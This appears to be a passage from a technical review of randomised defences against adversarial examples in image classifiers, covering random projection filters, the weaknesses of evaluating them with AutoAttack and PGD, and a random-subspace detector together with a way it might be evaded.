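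The AutoAttack column may overstate the robustness of the randomised networks. AutoAttack is normally stronger than a 20-step PGD attack, as it is in the row without randomness, but every randomised network scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. With a larger network, RPF scored 63.7% under PGD and 68.7% under AutoAttack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) identifies a flaw that could cause this: AutoAttack accepts an adversarial image as soon as the system misclassifies it once, and against a random system that one error may be due to chance. The paper's corrected version of AutoAttack evaluated each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy, and its results came close to those of PGD with EOT.

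The results for longer attacks are also consistent with the averaging argument. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 steadily lowered the accuracy of the network without randomness but hardly affected the networks with it. If every step uses the same draw, extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to filters that the system will discard.

### The missing test of random filters

The main paper on RPF reports no attack that averages gradients over many sets of filters, and no later EOT test appears to have been published. Results for other randomised defences suggest that such an attack could remove much of the gain. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a highly randomised system that had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, close to RPF's score. A PGD attack with 500 steps reduced this to 54.0%. Creating the attack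 on a version without the system's special rule for combining predictions reduced it to 32.6%, and adding EOT reduced it to 27.5%. Further adjustments, including up to 100 draws per step and a different loss function, reduced it to 11.3%. EOT alone therefore accounted for only part of the drop, and the rest came from fitting the attack to the system.

Adding a random component to adversarial training does not always help. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack on a defence that applies random masks to images before classifying them. Under this attack, which averaged gradients over 40 masks at each step, the adversarially trained version of the defence was less accurate than adversarial training alone. Popovic and colleagues found the same for learned noise. They may also have found the cause, which is that training examples made by attacking a single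 random draw are too weak. RPF's training examples are made the same way, so it could have the same problem. That would explain why RPF is more accurate on clean images than ordinary adversarial training.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that approximate gradients made a defence that applies many random image transformations look much stronger in its original evaluation than it did under exact gradients.

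By comparison, gains that survive an adaptive attack tend to be small. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) uses a projection fitted to the data instead of drawn at random. With ten directions, it improved ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an EOT attack by 1 to 2 percentage points across several kinds of training.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, removed the fresh randomness from RPF. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a vote over 30 fresh draws from the original design:

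| System on CIFAR-10 | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 networks with fixed filters | 86.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| 30 draws of fresh filters | 85.8% | 62.5% | 65.9% |

If these figures are reliable, fresh filters are unnecessary, and the protection comes from training and voting. But a fixed vote always gives the same answer to the same image, so lucky errors cannot explain why it too scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. More likely, the attacks did not follow the gradient of the vote itself. Attacking the summed scores of all 11 networks directly would settle whether this is the reason.

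Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a vote over enough fixed draws is nearly as robust as the random system, but 11 is far from enough. Suppose every permitted perturbation of an image fools at most 40% of draws. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each of which can take up to 17 levels within 8/255 of the original. By their formula, a vote needs about 87 million draws to have a 99% chance of staying correct for every combination of these levels. The theorem also assumes that the fixed draws come from an already trained random system, whereas the experiment trained each network for its own filters.

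More recent work has adopted the design, still without the missing test. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) adds random projection filters and noise to a network that combines several types of medical image. Its training procedure again draws one set of filters for the attack and another for the prediction, and its main robustness comparison uses PGD.

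### Detecting attacks by disagreement between projections

*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* uses random projections to flag suspicious images, leaving the classifier unchanged. The method works on the 512 features that the network passes to its last layer:

1. Average the features of clean images in each class to obtain a prototype for the class.
2. Project the features of a new image, and all the prototypes, with eight random matrices to 16 dimensions each.
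3. In each projection, find the nearest prototype and record its class.
4. Flag the image if too few of the eight projections agree on a class.

The attacker knew the classifier's weights but did not try to avoid detection. The paper reports AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For attacks aimed at any wrong class, AUC was between 0.92 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On mini-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images, it was 0.74 to 0.87, even with 32 projections. For attacks aimed at a particular class on CIFAR-10, it was about 0.86 to 0.89, except for FGSM, where it was barely above 0.5.

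Two rival detectors did much worse, but in this comparison they had only a small set of clean images to learn from. With ten times as many images, one of them improved from 0.55 to 0.86 against PGD with ResNet-18. The random-projection detector's score hardly changed, at 0.97, so its clearest advantage is that it needs little data.

The paper's explanation is that some projections weaken the features an attacker has manipulated. The geometry of random projection offers a simpler one. Let p be the nearest prototype to a feature vector x, q another prototype and m the point halfway between them. The squared distance from x to q exceeds the squared distance to p by

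2(p − q)·(x − m).

A projection changes the nearest prototype when it reverses the sign of this inner product. The probability of reversal depends only on the sketch dimension and on the cosine between p − q and x − m, which is small when x lies close to the boundary between the two prototypes. In 16 dimensions, the probability is 35% at a cosine of 0.1 and 2% at a cosine of 0.5. With two classes, all eight projections agree with the full features 3% of the time at a cosine of 0.1 and 87% of the time at 0.5. The detector therefore gives a noisy measure of how close an image lies to a boundary, and many attacks stop soon after crossing one.

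This explains why more accurate projections make the detector worse. At a cosine of 0.1, raising the dimension from 16 to 128 cuts the chance of reversal from 35% to 13%, so borderline images cause less disagreement. In the experiments, the same change reduced AUC for PGD from 0.96 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.78 on SVHN. A detector that measured the distance to the boundary directly, with no random matrix, might do as well, but the paper does not test this. This account also does not explain the near-chance result for FGSM attacks aimed at a particular class.

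An attacker might evade the detector by changing an image until its features lie much closer to a wrong prototype than to any other, as in the feature-matching attack that Anderson and colleagues describe. Because the projections approximately preserve distances, nearly all of them would then assign the image to the wrong class. The attacker doesn't need to know the projection matrices, so drawing new ones for every image would not help. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* points out that its voting rule has no usable gradient, but this attack can use the gradient of the distance to the prototype instead. The paper leaves attacks on the detector to future work.
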